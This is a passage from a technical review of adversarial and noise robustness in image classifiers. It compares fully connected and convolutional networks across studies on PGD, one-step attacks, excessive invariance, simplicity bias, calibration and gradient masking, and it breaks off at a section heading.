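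*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) argues that removing high frequencies doesn't reduce vulnerability, because an attacker can search for low-frequency perturbations instead. This suggests that high frequencies aren't the main cause of vulnerability. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) tested low- and high-frequency attacks on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. With a limit of 8/255, PGD succeeded on 79% of 400 samples when restricted to low frequencies and on 82% when restricted to high ones.

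Training on blurred images doesn't solve the problem either. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) filtered 30% or 50% of the training images to make convolutional networks rely on selected frequencies. None of the networks was more robust to PGD than one trained on ordinary images. The paper cautions that filtering may be too weak, because the networks can still use whatever information the filter leaves in the images.

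## Fully connected and convolutional networks measured side by side

Even when we know which patterns change a network's answer, we still need to measure how strong those patterns have to be. To compare fully connected and convolutional networks, experimenters have to give both the same images and the same perturbation. Experiments that do this have produced conflicting results about which architecture is more stable.

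### Two networks with 450,000 parameters

The closest match for random noise is a pair of small networks that Forouzesh and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10. The fully connected one has two hidden layers of 140 units. The convolutional one has a layer of five filters, a hidden layer of 100 units and an output layer. The parameter counts in the table include biases and again assume 3 × 3 filters without padding.

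| Layer | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| First | 430,220 | 140 |
| Second | 19,740 | 450,100 |
| Output | 1,410 | 1,010 |
| Total | 451,370 | 451,250 |

The convolutional network's filters have only 140 parameters, so almost all of its parameters are in fully connected layers. The two networks have the same depth, but the large layer receives raw pixels in the fully connected network and 4,500 filtered values in the convolutional one.

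After training, the convolutional network had much lower noise sensitivity S and test loss than the fully connected network. Forouzesh and colleagues also trained larger versions, with up to 1.7 million parameters for fully connected networks and 10 million for convolutional ones. Some convolutional networks still had lower S and loss than fully connected networks with fewer parameters.

Even this small number of filter weights can matter because every pixel value passes through them. A filter that averages nine neighbouring pixels of one colour reduces independent noise from a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.033 and barely changes smooth areas of the picture. The next layer can undo part of this noise reduction because neighbouring averages share pixels and therefore noise. A fully connected network could learn the same averaging, but would have to do so separately for every unit and position.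 The paper does not show what the five filters learned, so this explanation is a guess.

Forouzesh and colleagues used only 1,000 of the 50,000 training images, because reaching a training loss near zero on all of them takes too much computation. The comparison may therefore not hold for networks trained on the full set. The researchers stopped each run once the loss had fallen below 0.00001 ten times, or after 2,000 passes through the data, and averaged the results of ten runs.

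The size of the logits also complicates the comparison. Both networks started from standard normal weights, and this initialization alone gives the fully connected network about five times the S of the convolutional one before training. Dividing the fully connected network's logits by 2.2 would remove a fivefold difference in S without changing any prediction. The test loss also depends on the size of the logits, and the paper gives no accuracy for either network. The experiment therefore shows that noise moves the convolutional network's logits less, but not whether it changes that network's predictions less often.

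### Five datasets under PGD

Singla and colleagues measured robust accuracy under PGD attacks with l2 and l∞ limits on perturbation size. They plot the results against ε but don't tabulate them, so the summary gives the direction of each difference instead of percentages.

| Images | Networks compared | Clean accuracy | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | Fully connected; shift-invariant convolutional | Similar | Fully connected higher, especially at large ε |
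| SVHN | Fully connected; ResNets | ResNets much higher | Fully connected higher, especially at large ε |
| CIFAR-10 | Sparse fully connected and AlexNet; ResNets | ResNets higher | ResNets lose accuracy faster |
| ImageNet | AlexNet; VGG, ResNet and others | AlexNet lower | AlexNet more robust |

The results on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST are the easiest to interpret, because a difference in clean accuracy can't explain them. The fully connected networks have one to three hidden layers of 256 to 2,048 units. The convolutional networks have one convolutional layer, global average pooling and an output layer. Networks of equal width can differ greatly in size. A fully connected network with one hidden layer of 256 units has 203,530 parameters, while a convolutional network with 256 filters of 3 × 3 pixels has 5,130. The padding experiment on MNIST avoids this problem by keeping the number of parameters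 fixed, and there too the less invariant networks were more robust.

On SVHN, the ResNets are more accurate than the fully connected networks at the smallest perturbation size ε and less accurate at the largest. Suppose a ResNet has a robust accuracy of 95% at ε = 0, 60% at 0.1 and 10% at 0.2, while a fully connected network has 80%, 55% and 30%. The ResNet would be the better choice against an attack of size 0.1, but the fully connected network would be better against an attack of size 0.2.

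ResNets also differ from the fully connected networks in depth, skip connections and batch normalization, and Singla and colleagues cite evidence that batch normalization makes networks easier to fool. The ResNets' higher accuracy could also contribute to their sensitivity. Using faint patterns helps a network classify more images correctly, but an attacker can change those patterns with a small perturbation. Attacking a ResNet partway through training, when its accuracy matches the fully connected network's, would help separate the effects of accuracy and architecture.

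Singla and colleagues trained the fully connected network in the CIFAR-10 comparison with β-lasso, a method that pushes most weights to zero. Its predicted class stayed the same under 29% of random shifts, compared with 35% for AlexNet and more than 75% for every ResNet. AlexNet is convolutional, so this comparison is better evidence about shift invariance than about convolution. The fully connected network and AlexNet also had lower clean accuracy than the ResNets, so even if their robust accuracy falls more slowly as ε grows, it may not be higher at every ε.

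On ImageNet, AlexNet has a shift consistency of 78%, while the other convolutional networks in the comparison all exceed 85%. AlexNet is also more robust than VGG networks without batch normalization, so batch normalization can't be the whole explanation. But AlexNet is also shallower and less accurate than the others, and one outlier isn't enough to determine which of these properties matters.

Singla and colleagues found the same association when they compared two vision transformers with two large ResNets. The transformers were much more robust and had consistencies of 78% and 84%, compared with 87% and 88% for the ResNets. The closest pair differed in consistency by about four points, which is small compared with the difference in robustness and suggests that something other than invariance also contributed.

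### The opposite order under a one-step attack

Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, found the opposite ranking. They trained three networks 20 times each on MNIST and on CIFAR-10: LeNet, ResNet50 and a fully connected network with one hidden layer of 7,500 units. They chose the fully connected network's size, 23.1 million parameters, to be of the same order as ResNet50's. LeNet, in its usual version for colour images, has about 62,000 parameters.

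They attacked the networks with the fast gradient sign method at nine values of ε from 0 to 0.3, on pixel values between 0 and 1. If f(ε) is the accuracy at ε, their robustness score is

$$R=\frac{1}{0.3\,f(0)}\int_0^{0.3}f(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon$$

R is the share of clean accuracy that remains under attack, averaged over the interval of ε. It equals 1 if the attack has no effect at any ε.

| Images and stage of training | Fully connected | LeNet | ResNet50 |
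|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, end of training | 0.313 | 0.521 | 0.572 |
| CIFAR-10, after 1 pass | 0.087 | 0.156 | 0.222 |
| CIFAR-10, after 10 passes | 0.064 | 0.054 | 0.073 |
| CIFAR-10, after 50 passes | 0.046 | 0.063 | 0.062 |
| CIFAR-10, end of training | 0.034 | 0.097 | 0.139 |

On MNIST, the fully connected network gets the same score as a network that keeps its full accuracy up to ε = 0.094 and then fails on every image. For ResNet50, the corresponding ε is 0.172. Kunhardt and colleagues tested the statistical significance of differences between datasets, but not between architectures. Still, the gap of 0.208 between the fully connected network and LeNet on MNIST is too large to be explained by random differences in the initial weights, since the standard deviation over the 20 runs was 0.001 for the fully connected network and 0.011 for LeNet.

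The CIFAR-10 scores are much less informative. A network with a clean accuracy of 80%, about ResNet50's peak in these experiments, could be reduced to guessing among the ten classes by the weakest attack, at ε = 0.0125, and stay at 10% accuracy for every larger ε. With the trapezoid rule that Kunhardt and colleagues used, it would score 0.143, slightly above ResNet50's 0.139. A network that is wrong on every attacked image would score 0.021. The scores of ResNet50 and the fully connected network could therefore differ only because one guesses under attack and the other is nearly always wrong, even if both are equally sensitive to small perturbations.

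Dividing by the clean accuracy creates another weakness. A network that assigns every image to the same class has an accuracy of 10% at every ε, so it gets a perfect score of 1. This may be why all three networks score higher after one pass through CIFAR-10 than after ten.

The ranking also depends on the length of training. After 10 and 25 passes, the fully connected network scores higher than LeNet on CIFAR-10, but by the end of training, LeNet's score is almost three times as high.

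The choice of images and task had an even larger effect than the architecture. Kunhardt and colleagues averaged MNIST digits with CIFAR-10 photographs and trained networks to name either the digit or the object. With the same kind of images for both tasks, the fully connected network scored 0.150 on digits and 0.023 on objects. It was again the least robust of the three networks on both tasks.

### What these attacks can miss

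Networks that resist the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, may fail completely against attacks that take more steps. In *NERO-Net*, Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026) used evolutionary search to design a convolutional network that would resist attacks after ordinary training. They compared it with an earlier network, NSGA-Net, on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, counting only images that each network classified correctly without an attack. Under the one-step attack, NERO-Net still classified 47.9% of these images correctly and NSGA-Net 39.7%. Under PGD with 20 steps, the figures fell to 0.1% and zero.

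Such results make it risky to infer from Kunhardt and colleagues' scores that convolutional networks are harder to fool. A single-step attack works best when the loss changes almost linearly between the original image and the attacked one. The loss of a wide network with one hidden layer may be closer to linear than that of a 50-layer ResNet, particularly over steps as large as 0.3. If so, the attack would find nearly the worst perturbation for the fully connected network but miss it for ResNet50. Running PGD on the same trained networks could test this conjecture, and Kunhardt and colleagues list attacks such as PGD as future work.

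Singla and colleagues used PGD with ten steps of size ε/5 from one random starting point. The steps add up to 2ε, enough to cross the whole set of allowed perturbations, so the attack is much stronger than a single step. But with only one starting point and ten steps, it can still miss worse perturbations, and it may miss more of them on one architecture than on the other.

Large logits can weaken PGD, which follows the gradient of the loss, because that gradient shrinks as a correct prediction becomes more confident. In single precision, the usual number format for neural networks, a probability rounds to exactly 1 once the correct class's logit leads the others by about 17. The derivative of the loss with respect to that logit is then zero, so the gradient no longer directs the attack to lower it. The gradient still directs the attack to raise the other logits, until their probabilities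 round to zero at a lead of around 100. If fully connected networks had larger logit gaps than convolutional ones, PGD could overstate their robustness more. Singla and colleagues do not report the gaps.

AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that many researchers now use as a standard test, offers some protection. Valentim and colleagues describe one component that adapts the step size of PGD during the attack and another that uses a loss based on a ratio of differences between logits. Multiplying all logits by ten doesn't change that ratio, so the attack works equally well on networks with high and low confidence. Another component, the Square attack, doesn't need gradients.

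### Newer comparisons and very wide networks

Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, used AutoAttack on both architectures. Their main comparison is between neural networks and kernel machines, which classify an image by its similarity to the training images:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\,K(x,x_i)$$

Here K measures the similarity between x and the training image x_i, and training sets the weights α_i. The experiments included fully connected networks, LeNet-5 and a wide ResNet, on image datasets such as Fashion-MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. Kernel machines were on average more robust than both the fully connected networks and LeNet. In some cases with more than two classes, their robust accuracy was up to 40 percentage points higher, with nearly the same clean accuracy.

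The two main kernels in these experiments, the Gaussian and the Laplacian, do not encode which pixels are neighbours, so a classifier can be highly robust without locality or weight sharing. Fully connected networks also lack these properties but were easier to fool than the kernel machines. Leaving out convolution is therefore not enough to make a classifier robust.

Network size also affects sensitivity. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) argues that a classifier needs more parameters to be stable than to fit its training data. It reports experiments on fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers, trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and on convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, each in several widths. The widest fully connected network had eight layers of up to 16,384 units, or about 1.9 billion parameters for MNIST images.

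Robustness is harder to measure at that size. The experiment used an attack that searched for the smallest l2 perturbation that changes the predicted class. In some cases, mainly on the largest models, it found none within the maximum radius. This can mean that the network is very robust or that the attack does not work on it. Leaving these cases out of the average would make the largest networks look less robust than the attack results suggest, but counting them as proof of robustness would rely too much on the attack.

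If robustness depends on overparameterization, comparing networks of different sizes mixes the effect of size with that of architecture. Two comparisons are open to this objection: Singla and colleagues' comparison of fully connected and convolutional networks on MNIST, and Kunhardt and colleagues' comparison of LeNet and fully connected networks, which differ in size by a factor of more than 300.

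### Why adversarial training hides the architecture

Many studies of architecture and robustness use adversarial training. Valentim and colleagues criticize these studies because adversarial training makes the architecture's own contribution hard to see, and because most of them cover only residual networks. After adversarial training, robust accuracy depends on the network's size, the learning rate, the length of training and the attack used in training, as well as on the arrangement of its layers.

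In Valentim and colleagues' experiments, NERO-Net did better than NSGA-Net under the one-step attack after ordinary training. After adversarial training, it did worse under AutoAttack, still correctly classifying 40.4% of the images it had classified correctly before the attack, compared with 47.1% for NSGA-Net. Valentim and colleagues suspect that the shared training settings suited the smaller NSGA-Net, which has 3.4 million parameters compared with NERO-Net's 26.7 million. With an l2 limit of 0.5, however, NERO-Net stayed ahead under a shorter version of AutoAttack, with 71.0% against 60.8%.

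Comparing networks after adversarial training measures how robust each architecture can become under a given training method. A fully connected network might do worse than a convolutional one in such a test simply because it learns less from the same number of images, so the result would not show which of the two is easier to fool after ordinary training.

### How far the findings conflict

The noise result of Forouzesh and colleagues and the PGD results of Singla and colleagues can both be true of the same pair of networks. Suppose the two have the following values at a typical image:

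| | Fully connected | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|
| Logit gap | 20 | 2 |
| Length of the gradient of the gap | 10 | 4 |
| Typical change under noise of standard deviation 0.1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| First-order distance to the other class | 2 | 0.5 |

Noise moves the convolutional network's logits less than half as much as the fully connected network's, but an adversarial perturbation only a quarter as long is enough to change its prediction. Noise almost never changes either network's prediction. For the convolutional network, the typical change is a fifth of the gap between the two largest logits, so the prediction changes about once in 3.5 million trials.

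The example depends on the two networks having different logit gaps. The contrast between random and chosen perturbations is not always enough to produce it, because a network whose Jacobian norm is less than about a third of the other's also responds less to the worst small perturbation. If the norms are closer, the convolutional network could respond more strongly in its worst direction than the fully connected one does in its own. Published results for the 450,000-parameter pair include neither the Jacobian norm nor the logit gap, so we can't tell which case applies.

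The temperature-scaling test that Forouzesh and colleagues ran on MNIST supports output scale as an explanation. They did not apply temperature scaling to the two networks compared on CIFAR-10, so some or all of the difference in S between those networks could be a difference in output scale.

The datasets barely overlap. Forouzesh and colleagues compared their equal-sized pair on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Singla and colleagues attacked plain fully connected networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, but used the sparse network on CIFAR-10. The fully connected network of Kunhardt and colleagues scored nine times as high on MNIST as on CIFAR-10, so results from one dataset may not carry over to the other. No experiment has yet tested whether the dataset explains the apparent conflict.

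Shift invariance makes the two groups' results harder to compare, because they studied different kinds of convolutional network. Singla and colleagues' MNIST networks average each feature map over all positions. Forouzesh and colleagues' small network passes its feature maps to a fully connected layer and is almost certainly not shift invariant.

In the example of the white dot and the black dot, the shift-invariant network is both easier to fool and more sensitive to noise. When both networks are scaled to output 1 for the white dot and −1 for the black one, the fully connected network outputs the value of the pixel with the dot, and its gradient has length 1. The shift-invariant network outputs the sum of all pixel values, and on a 28 × 28 image its gradient has length 28, so its S is 28² = 784 times as high.

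This is the opposite of what Forouzesh and colleagues found for their convolutional network. The apparent conflict between the noise and attack results may therefore partly reflect whether the convolutional networks used global average pooling. Measuring S on the MNIST networks of Singla and colleagues would test this directly. The padding experiment covers only half of the explanation, because it shows that more invariance went with lower robust accuracy but does not measure S.

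The disagreement between Singla and colleagues and Kunhardt and colleagues is harder to resolve, because both measured accuracy under attack on MNIST. Dividing by clean accuracy can't explain it, since ordinary networks of all these kinds classify nearly every MNIST digit correctly. LeNet's lack of average pooling could explain its higher score, but ResNet50 has global average pooling and scored even higher. Other possible explanations are the weak one-step attack and differences in training, such as the penalty on large weights that Kunhardt and colleagues used. The result of Singla and colleagues deserves more weight for MNIST because they used PGD, which provides stronger evidence, but it also needs confirmation with an attack stronger than PGD.

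### A fair comparison

A better experiment would compare at least four designs: a fully connected network, a convolutional network with a fully connected layer on its feature maps, and two convolutional networks with global pooling, one average and one max. Comparing the two pooled networks would show whether averaging lowers robustness more than invariance does. All the networks should have the same number of layers with weights, use He initialization, and either all use batch normalization or all omit it.

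Each design should be tested at several sizes, because results from one pair matched at 450,000 parameters may not hold for larger networks. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses several sizes on a small scale, with fully connected networks of 8 to 512 hidden units and convolutional networks of 8 to 64 filters. Plotting the results against parameter count would allow a comparison at equal size wherever the sizes of the two designs overlap.

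Fashion-MNIST and SVHN are suitable datasets because fully connected networks classify them reasonably well and the images are harder than MNIST digits. The comparison should also include CIFAR-10 to connect the results with the noise experiment. Every perturbation has to use the same pixel scale. If one network receives pixel values between 0 and 1 and another receives those values divided by a standard deviation of 0.25, an ε of 0.1 changes the original pixels four times as much for the first network.

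The networks should also have matching clean accuracy. One option is to compare them at points in training where their accuracy is equal, though this also changes their logits. Yadav and colleagues used a simpler method for part of their analysis. They took 388 Fashion-MNIST test images that every model classified correctly and estimated the smallest successful l∞ perturbation for each image and model, using a binary search over ε with AutoAttack. This comparison does not depend on how many images each model gets wrong, but it favours easy images, so the full robust accuracy curves should accompany it.

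Measuring these distances also avoids the problem of choosing an ε at which every network fails. When an attack finds no adversarial example within the maximum radius, the result should be recorded as "more than this radius". The median distance is still known as long as the attack succeeds on more than half of the images. Using AutoAttack under both l2 and l∞ limits, together with an attack that uses no gradients, would reduce the risk that one architecture seems more robust only because its gradients are less useful to the attack.

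To avoid tuning one architecture against the attack, researchers should choose the training settings by accuracy on separate, unaltered images, as Yadav and colleagues did. They should also measure the networks at several points in training. In some of the runs for *The Price of Robustness*, networks of all widths trained for the same seven passes through the data, which separates the effects of size and training time.

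The architecture whose scores vary more between runs determines how many runs a comparison needs. In Kunhardt and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the final scores had a standard deviation of 0.0003 for the fully connected network and 0.038 for ResNet50. With five runs, the standard error of the ResNet50 average would be about 0.017, which is large compared with the difference of 0.042 between ResNet50 and LeNet. Their 20 runs reduce it to about 0.009.

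Most importantly, both kinds of measurement have to come from the same trained networks. For noise, these are S, the Jacobian norm of the logits and the share of predictions that noise changes. For attacks, they are the measured distances and robust accuracies. At each image, the researchers should also record the lead h over the nearest competing class and the length g of its gradient. To first order, the ratio of the distances in a fully connected network F and a convolutional network C is

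$$\frac{D_F}{D_C}=\frac{h_F/h_C}{g_F/g_C}$$

In the earlier example, the logit gap is 10 times as large in the fully connected network as in the convolutional one, and the gradient is 2.5 times as long, so the distance is 4 times as large. If real networks show the same pattern, the noise and PGD results agree, and the convolutional network is easier to fool because its logit gap is smaller. If the convolutional network has the longer gradient at an equal gap, its logits should also respond more strongly to noise, and the result for the 450,000-parameter pair would not extend to that network.

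## What a sensitivity score says about reliability

A reliable image classifier should be right about images like those it trained on. It should stay right when an attacker changes an image slightly, and when noise, fog or a different camera changes it. It should also be confident only when it is right. A network can do one of these things well and fail at another, so we have to compare a sensitivity score with each of them separately.

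### A classifier that never changes its answer

A classifier that gives every image the same ten logits has zero sensitivity. It is perfectly robust in the sense that no perturbation changes its answer, but on ten equally common classes it is right only 10% of the time, with or without an attack. If its logits are all equal, it gives each class a probability of 10%, which matches its accuracy. If its logit for "cat" is 20 higher than the others, it gives "cat" a probability of almost 100% for every image and is wrong on 90% of them.

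High sensitivity does not rule out good performance either, because enlarging a good network's logits raises S without changing any of its predictions.

| Claim | Is a low score sufficient? | Is a low score necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Right on images like the training data | No, the constant classifier is usually wrong | No, rescaling raises the score without adding errors |
| Right under adversarial perturbation | Only if the network starts from the right class and its steepest slope nearby is small relative to the logit gap | No, a large logit gap can make up for a steep slope |
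| Right under natural corruption or on new data | No, the network may rely on a cue that disappears | No, the score may measure a different kind of change |
| Confident only when right | No, the constant classifier can be certain and wrong | No, confident answers on similar images require steep logits |

### Changes that a network should notice

One extra stroke can turn a 3 into an 8. A network that still classifies the image as a 3 is very stable, but it is wrong. Researchers call this excessive invariance.

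Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, studied excessive invariance with invertible networks, which have as many outputs as inputs and lose no information about the image. A few outputs serve as logits, and the rest don't affect the classification. The researchers combined the logits from one image with the remaining outputs from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second one, but the network gave it exactly the logits of the first.

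This worked for almost any pair of images from MNIST or ImageNet. The ImageNet network was about as accurate as VGG19 and ResNet18, with an error rate of 29.5% compared with their 28.7% and 30.4%. For an ordinary ResNet152, which can't be run backwards, a gradient-based search found images with nearly the same logits but different content. A fully connected invertible network had the same weakness. It learned to separate two spheres in 100 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 10, and classified every point correctly, but the researchers could still move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction.

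These changes are large, so a score based on small noise around test images can't detect them. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for changes that alter an image's class within the l∞ limits that researchers use to test robustness on MNIST. For each of 100 test digits, their algorithm searched for a similar training image of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and moved the digit towards it as far as the limit allowed. They also altered 50 digits by hand. They then asked 40 people to label the results, and counted a change as successful if at least 70% of the labels agreed on a new digit.

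When each pixel could change by at most 0.3, the algorithm succeeded on 21% of the digits and the manual changes on 26%. When the limit was 0.4, the algorithm succeeded on 37% and the manual changes on 88%. The next table shows how often three networks agreed with people on images whose label had changed.

| Network | Limit of 0.3 | Limit of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained with PGD at 0.3 | 0% | 16% |
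| Binary-ABS, a defence that models each digit separately | 0% | 8% |

The figures come from few images, but the ordinary network did best under both limits. When Tramèr and colleagues trained networks against increasingly strong attacks, the networks' agreement with people fell as their robustness rose. Even networks trained against limits below 0.1 did worse than an ordinary one. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, had also reported that classifiers trained to resist small perturbations were more likely than undefended ones to keep the same prediction when a change to the image altered its true class.

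One network in the study came with a mathematical proof that it classifies 87% of the MNIST test images correctly under every perturbation of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 images from the algorithm, its answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but people's labels only 63% of the time. On the 50 images altered by hand, its answers matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it counts the original label as the right answer for every perturbation within the limit, and that label was no longer right for many of these images.

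Such a network can still do well on the test set because the dataset contains cues that are predictive and hard to change. Tramèr and colleagues give the number of bright pixels as an example. In MNIST, this number helps identify an 8 and survives perturbations of 0.4, but people don't read digits by measuring ink. Training on rotated and shifted digits improved agreement with people, though networks trained against large perturbations still did worse than the ordinary one.

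Choosing a better limit can't fully solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change with an l2 length of 19. Random noise of the same length was invisible. A network that treats all changes of that length alike must either give the same answer for the pineapple as for the goldfinch or change its answer because of invisible noise.

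### Relying on a single cue

A network may also ignore most of an image because one part is enough to identify the class. Jacobsen and colleagues added a single pixel to the left border of each MNIST training digit, at a position that revealed the class. A ResNet made no errors on the training set but misclassified 73.8% of the test images, which lacked the pixel. In another version, each class had its own background texture during training, but textures were assigned at random in the test, and the error rate was 87.8%.

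A simple classifier shows how little a sensitivity score may reveal about this failure. Suppose it chooses the brightest of the ten possible positions of the code pixel, where the right position has a value of 1 and the others 0. Under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, it confuses two positions only if the difference between their values changes by about seven of its standard deviations. An l∞ attack has to change pixels by 0.5 to do the same. The classifier is thus virtually always right on digits with the code, under this noise and under attacks of 0.4, but it can only guess when the pixel is missing.

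In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) examined which cue a network uses when several are available. They made each image by placing an MNIST digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph. One class consisted of zeros above cars, and the other of ones above trucks. Either half could be used to identify the class. GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, reached 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone.

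The researchers trained four convolutional networks on the stacked images and then replaced one half of each test image at random. Replacing the photograph had practically no effect on the logits, but replacing the digit left them unrelated to the class of the original image. All four networks had learned to use the digit and ignore the photograph.

Fully connected networks behaved the same way on synthetic data. A single straight boundary could separate the classes along one coordinate, but the classes alternated in bands along the others, so separating them there required several boundaries. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all relied on the simple coordinate alone. A fully connected network with 2,000 hidden units relied on it alone even when each of 249 other coordinates could identify the class.

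Fully connected networks still relied on the simple cue when it was less reliable than the complex ones. The simple cue could identify the class for only 95% of the examples, while every complex cue could identify it for all of them. The networks reached about 95% test accuracy when the simple cue was included in training and 100% when it was left out.

Relying on one cue also makes a network easier to fool. A classifier that averaged all d cues in the synthetic data would have a boundary at a distance proportional to √d, because an attacker would have to change many coordinates. With one cue, the distance stays constant as d grows. For a DenseNet trained on the stacked images, a single perturbation that worked on many images had 99.3% of its strength on the digit. Adversarial training made fully connected networks somewhat more robust by combining several simple cues, but they still did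 not use the complex ones. Averaging the predictions of several networks did not remove the reliance on simple cues either.

A network can get a better Jacobian norm by ignoring information. If its derivatives with respect to the photograph are zero and those with respect to the digit stay the same, its norm is lower than that of a network that also uses the photograph.

### Natural corruptions and new data sources

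A network can do better on new data without being harder to attack. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) tested this with CLIP models, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions. They replaced the ReLUs in two convolutional image networks with smoother functions and trained the networks further on CIFAR-10. A setting β controls the smoothness. β = 1 gives an ordinary ReLU, and lower values give a smoother function.

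The table gives the accuracy of the ResNet-50 version. CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 are newly collected test sets with the same ten classes. CIFAR-10-C contains corrupted images, and its column shows the average accuracy over nine kinds of corruption. The PGD attack could change each pixel value by up to 0.03.

| β | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10.2 | CIFAR-10-C | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 96.01 | 90.20 | 86.00 | 79.70 | 41.21 |
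| 0.9 | 96.23 | 90.90 | 86.00 | 79.45 | 40.68 |
| 0.8 | 96.36 | 91.35 | 87.65 | 81.25 | 28.07 |
| 0.7 | 96.69 | 92.30 | 87.15 | 78.63 | 26.59 |

When β falls from 1 to 0.7, accuracy on the new test sets rises by one to two percentage points, while accuracy under PGD falls by almost 15. Average accuracy on the corrupted images is highest at β = 0.8, but a network can become more stable under one corruption and less stable under another. As β falls from 1 to 0.7, accuracy on blurred images rises from 92.3% to 93.9%, while accuracy on images with shot noise, the grain that appears in dim light, falls from 38.6% to 26.2%.

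Chang and colleagues suggest that resisting attacks requires a more complex decision boundary than classifying ordinary images. Their attack results are weak evidence for this. With the same limit of 0.03, the ResNet-50 with β = 1 kept an accuracy of 88.3% under a close variant of PGD and 27.5% under a version with momentum, so the first attack must have missed many perturbations that cause errors. Smoother functions may also give an attack more useful gradients, which would make the smoother networks look less robust simply because the attack works better on them.

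The benefit of smoothing also varies in the results on new data, which don't depend on attacks. On iWildCam, a set of photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, setting β to 0.9 raised the ResNet-50's F1 score (a combined measure of missed animals and false alarms) from 42.5 to 46.2 on familiar data sources, but on new sources the score fell from 27.4 to 27.0. The ResNet-101 improved on both, from 44.4 to 48.0 on familiar sources and from 27.5 to 30.9 on new ones. Both networks still scored far lower on new sources than on familiar ones.

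A conventional sensitivity score, which measures how much a logit varies along a straight path between two images of different classes, did not reflect the change in the networks. For the ResNet-50, the score stayed between 0.31 and 0.32 as β fell from 1 to 0.6. But when Chang and colleagues measured low and high frequencies separately, the ratio of low-frequency to high-frequency sensitivity rose from 1.59 to 2.42. They note that the total change in output also can't distinguish a complex function from a simple one with large outputs.

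The experiment shows that accuracy under attack can move in the opposite direction from accuracy on new photographs. None of these networks had adversarial training, so the results can't show whether that training helps or harms performance on new data.

### Confidence only when right

Sensitivity and confidence are linked through the size of the logits, a link that *LiST* (2026) uses to train robust and well-calibrated networks.

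A network can't classify two similar images with high confidence if its logits change too slowly. Suppose two images of different classes are a distance r apart, the logits have Lipschitz constant L, and the correct class leads by m at each image. Between the images, the difference between the two logits has to change by 2m, and it can change by at most √2 Lr. Hence

$$m\le\frac{L\,r}{\sqrt2}$$

With a Lipschitz constant of L = 1 and r = 1, the lead is at most 0.71, so a network with two classes can assign the right answer a probability of at most 67%. If the network is always right, this makes it underconfident. Assigning a probability of 99% requires a lead of 4.6, and therefore L of at least 6.5 for the same r.

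Raising L allows a network to give confident answers, whether right or wrong. On the stacked images, for example, a network that uses only the digit is just as confident when the photograph contradicts the digit, so its confidence doesn't indicate that part of the image points to another class. To check whether confidence is justified, we have to compare it with accuracy on corrupted and new images as well as on the usual test set.

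### When gradients vanish

A score can also be misleading about adversarial robustness itself. In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) uses the term gradient masking for defences that work by making gradients useless to an attack. A defender can do this unknowingly. The network may still be easy to fool, but attacks that follow the gradient can't find the inputs that fool it.

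*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) measured an extreme case in networks that recognize filled-in bubbles on ballots. The researchers ran the PGD attack on 500 marked and 500 unmarked bubbles and checked at each step whether the loss gradient was exactly zero. For a ResNet-20, it was zero at the first step on all 1,000 images. For a small convolutional network, it was zero on all 500 marked bubbles. A linear classifier had no zero gradients. The convolutional networks were so confident that their softmax probabilities rounded to exactly 1 and 0. An attack that fails for this numerical reason would make the convolutional networks look more robust than the linear classifier.

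Measuring the logits instead of the probabilities avoids this problem but not every kind of masking. Goodfellow puts a staircase function in front of a network, which rounds every pixel value to one of 255 steps:

$$h(x)=\frac{\lceil 255x\rceil}{255}$$

The rounding barely alters the image. But the rounding function is flat between steps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere, and so is the Jacobian of the whole network. Rounding distorts the noise sensitivity S much less, because noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves a pixel by about 25 steps.

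Goodfellow criticised CLEVER, a method that samples gradients at random points around an image, uses them to estimate the local Lipschitz constant, and converts that estimate into a distance within which the class should not change. With the staircase in place, the sampled gradients are zero, so CLEVER rates the network as highly robust. Replacing each jump with a narrow ramp makes the function continuous, as the method requires, but the samples can still miss the ramps. If the ramps fill 0.1% of the neighbourhood, 500 independent samples have a 61% chance of missing them all.

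In a reply, *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) points out that CLEVER uses logits, so saturated probabilities don't affect it, and that sampling many points makes it likely to escape a small region with masked gradients. The reply treats layers without useful derivatives as a separate case. These precautions improve the estimate, but finite sampling can't prove that the network has no steeper point.

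Researchers can test for masking by designing an attack for the particular defence. *Keep It Real* (2025) did this for defences that compress an image before classifying it. One of them, called Hyperprior, masked gradients strongly and was vulnerable to the new attacks. Two others, which reconstruct realistic detail after compression, lost only a little accuracy. A defence that interferes with gradients can therefore provide some real protection, but a standard gradient attack can't measure how much.

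### A vulnerable minority behind an average

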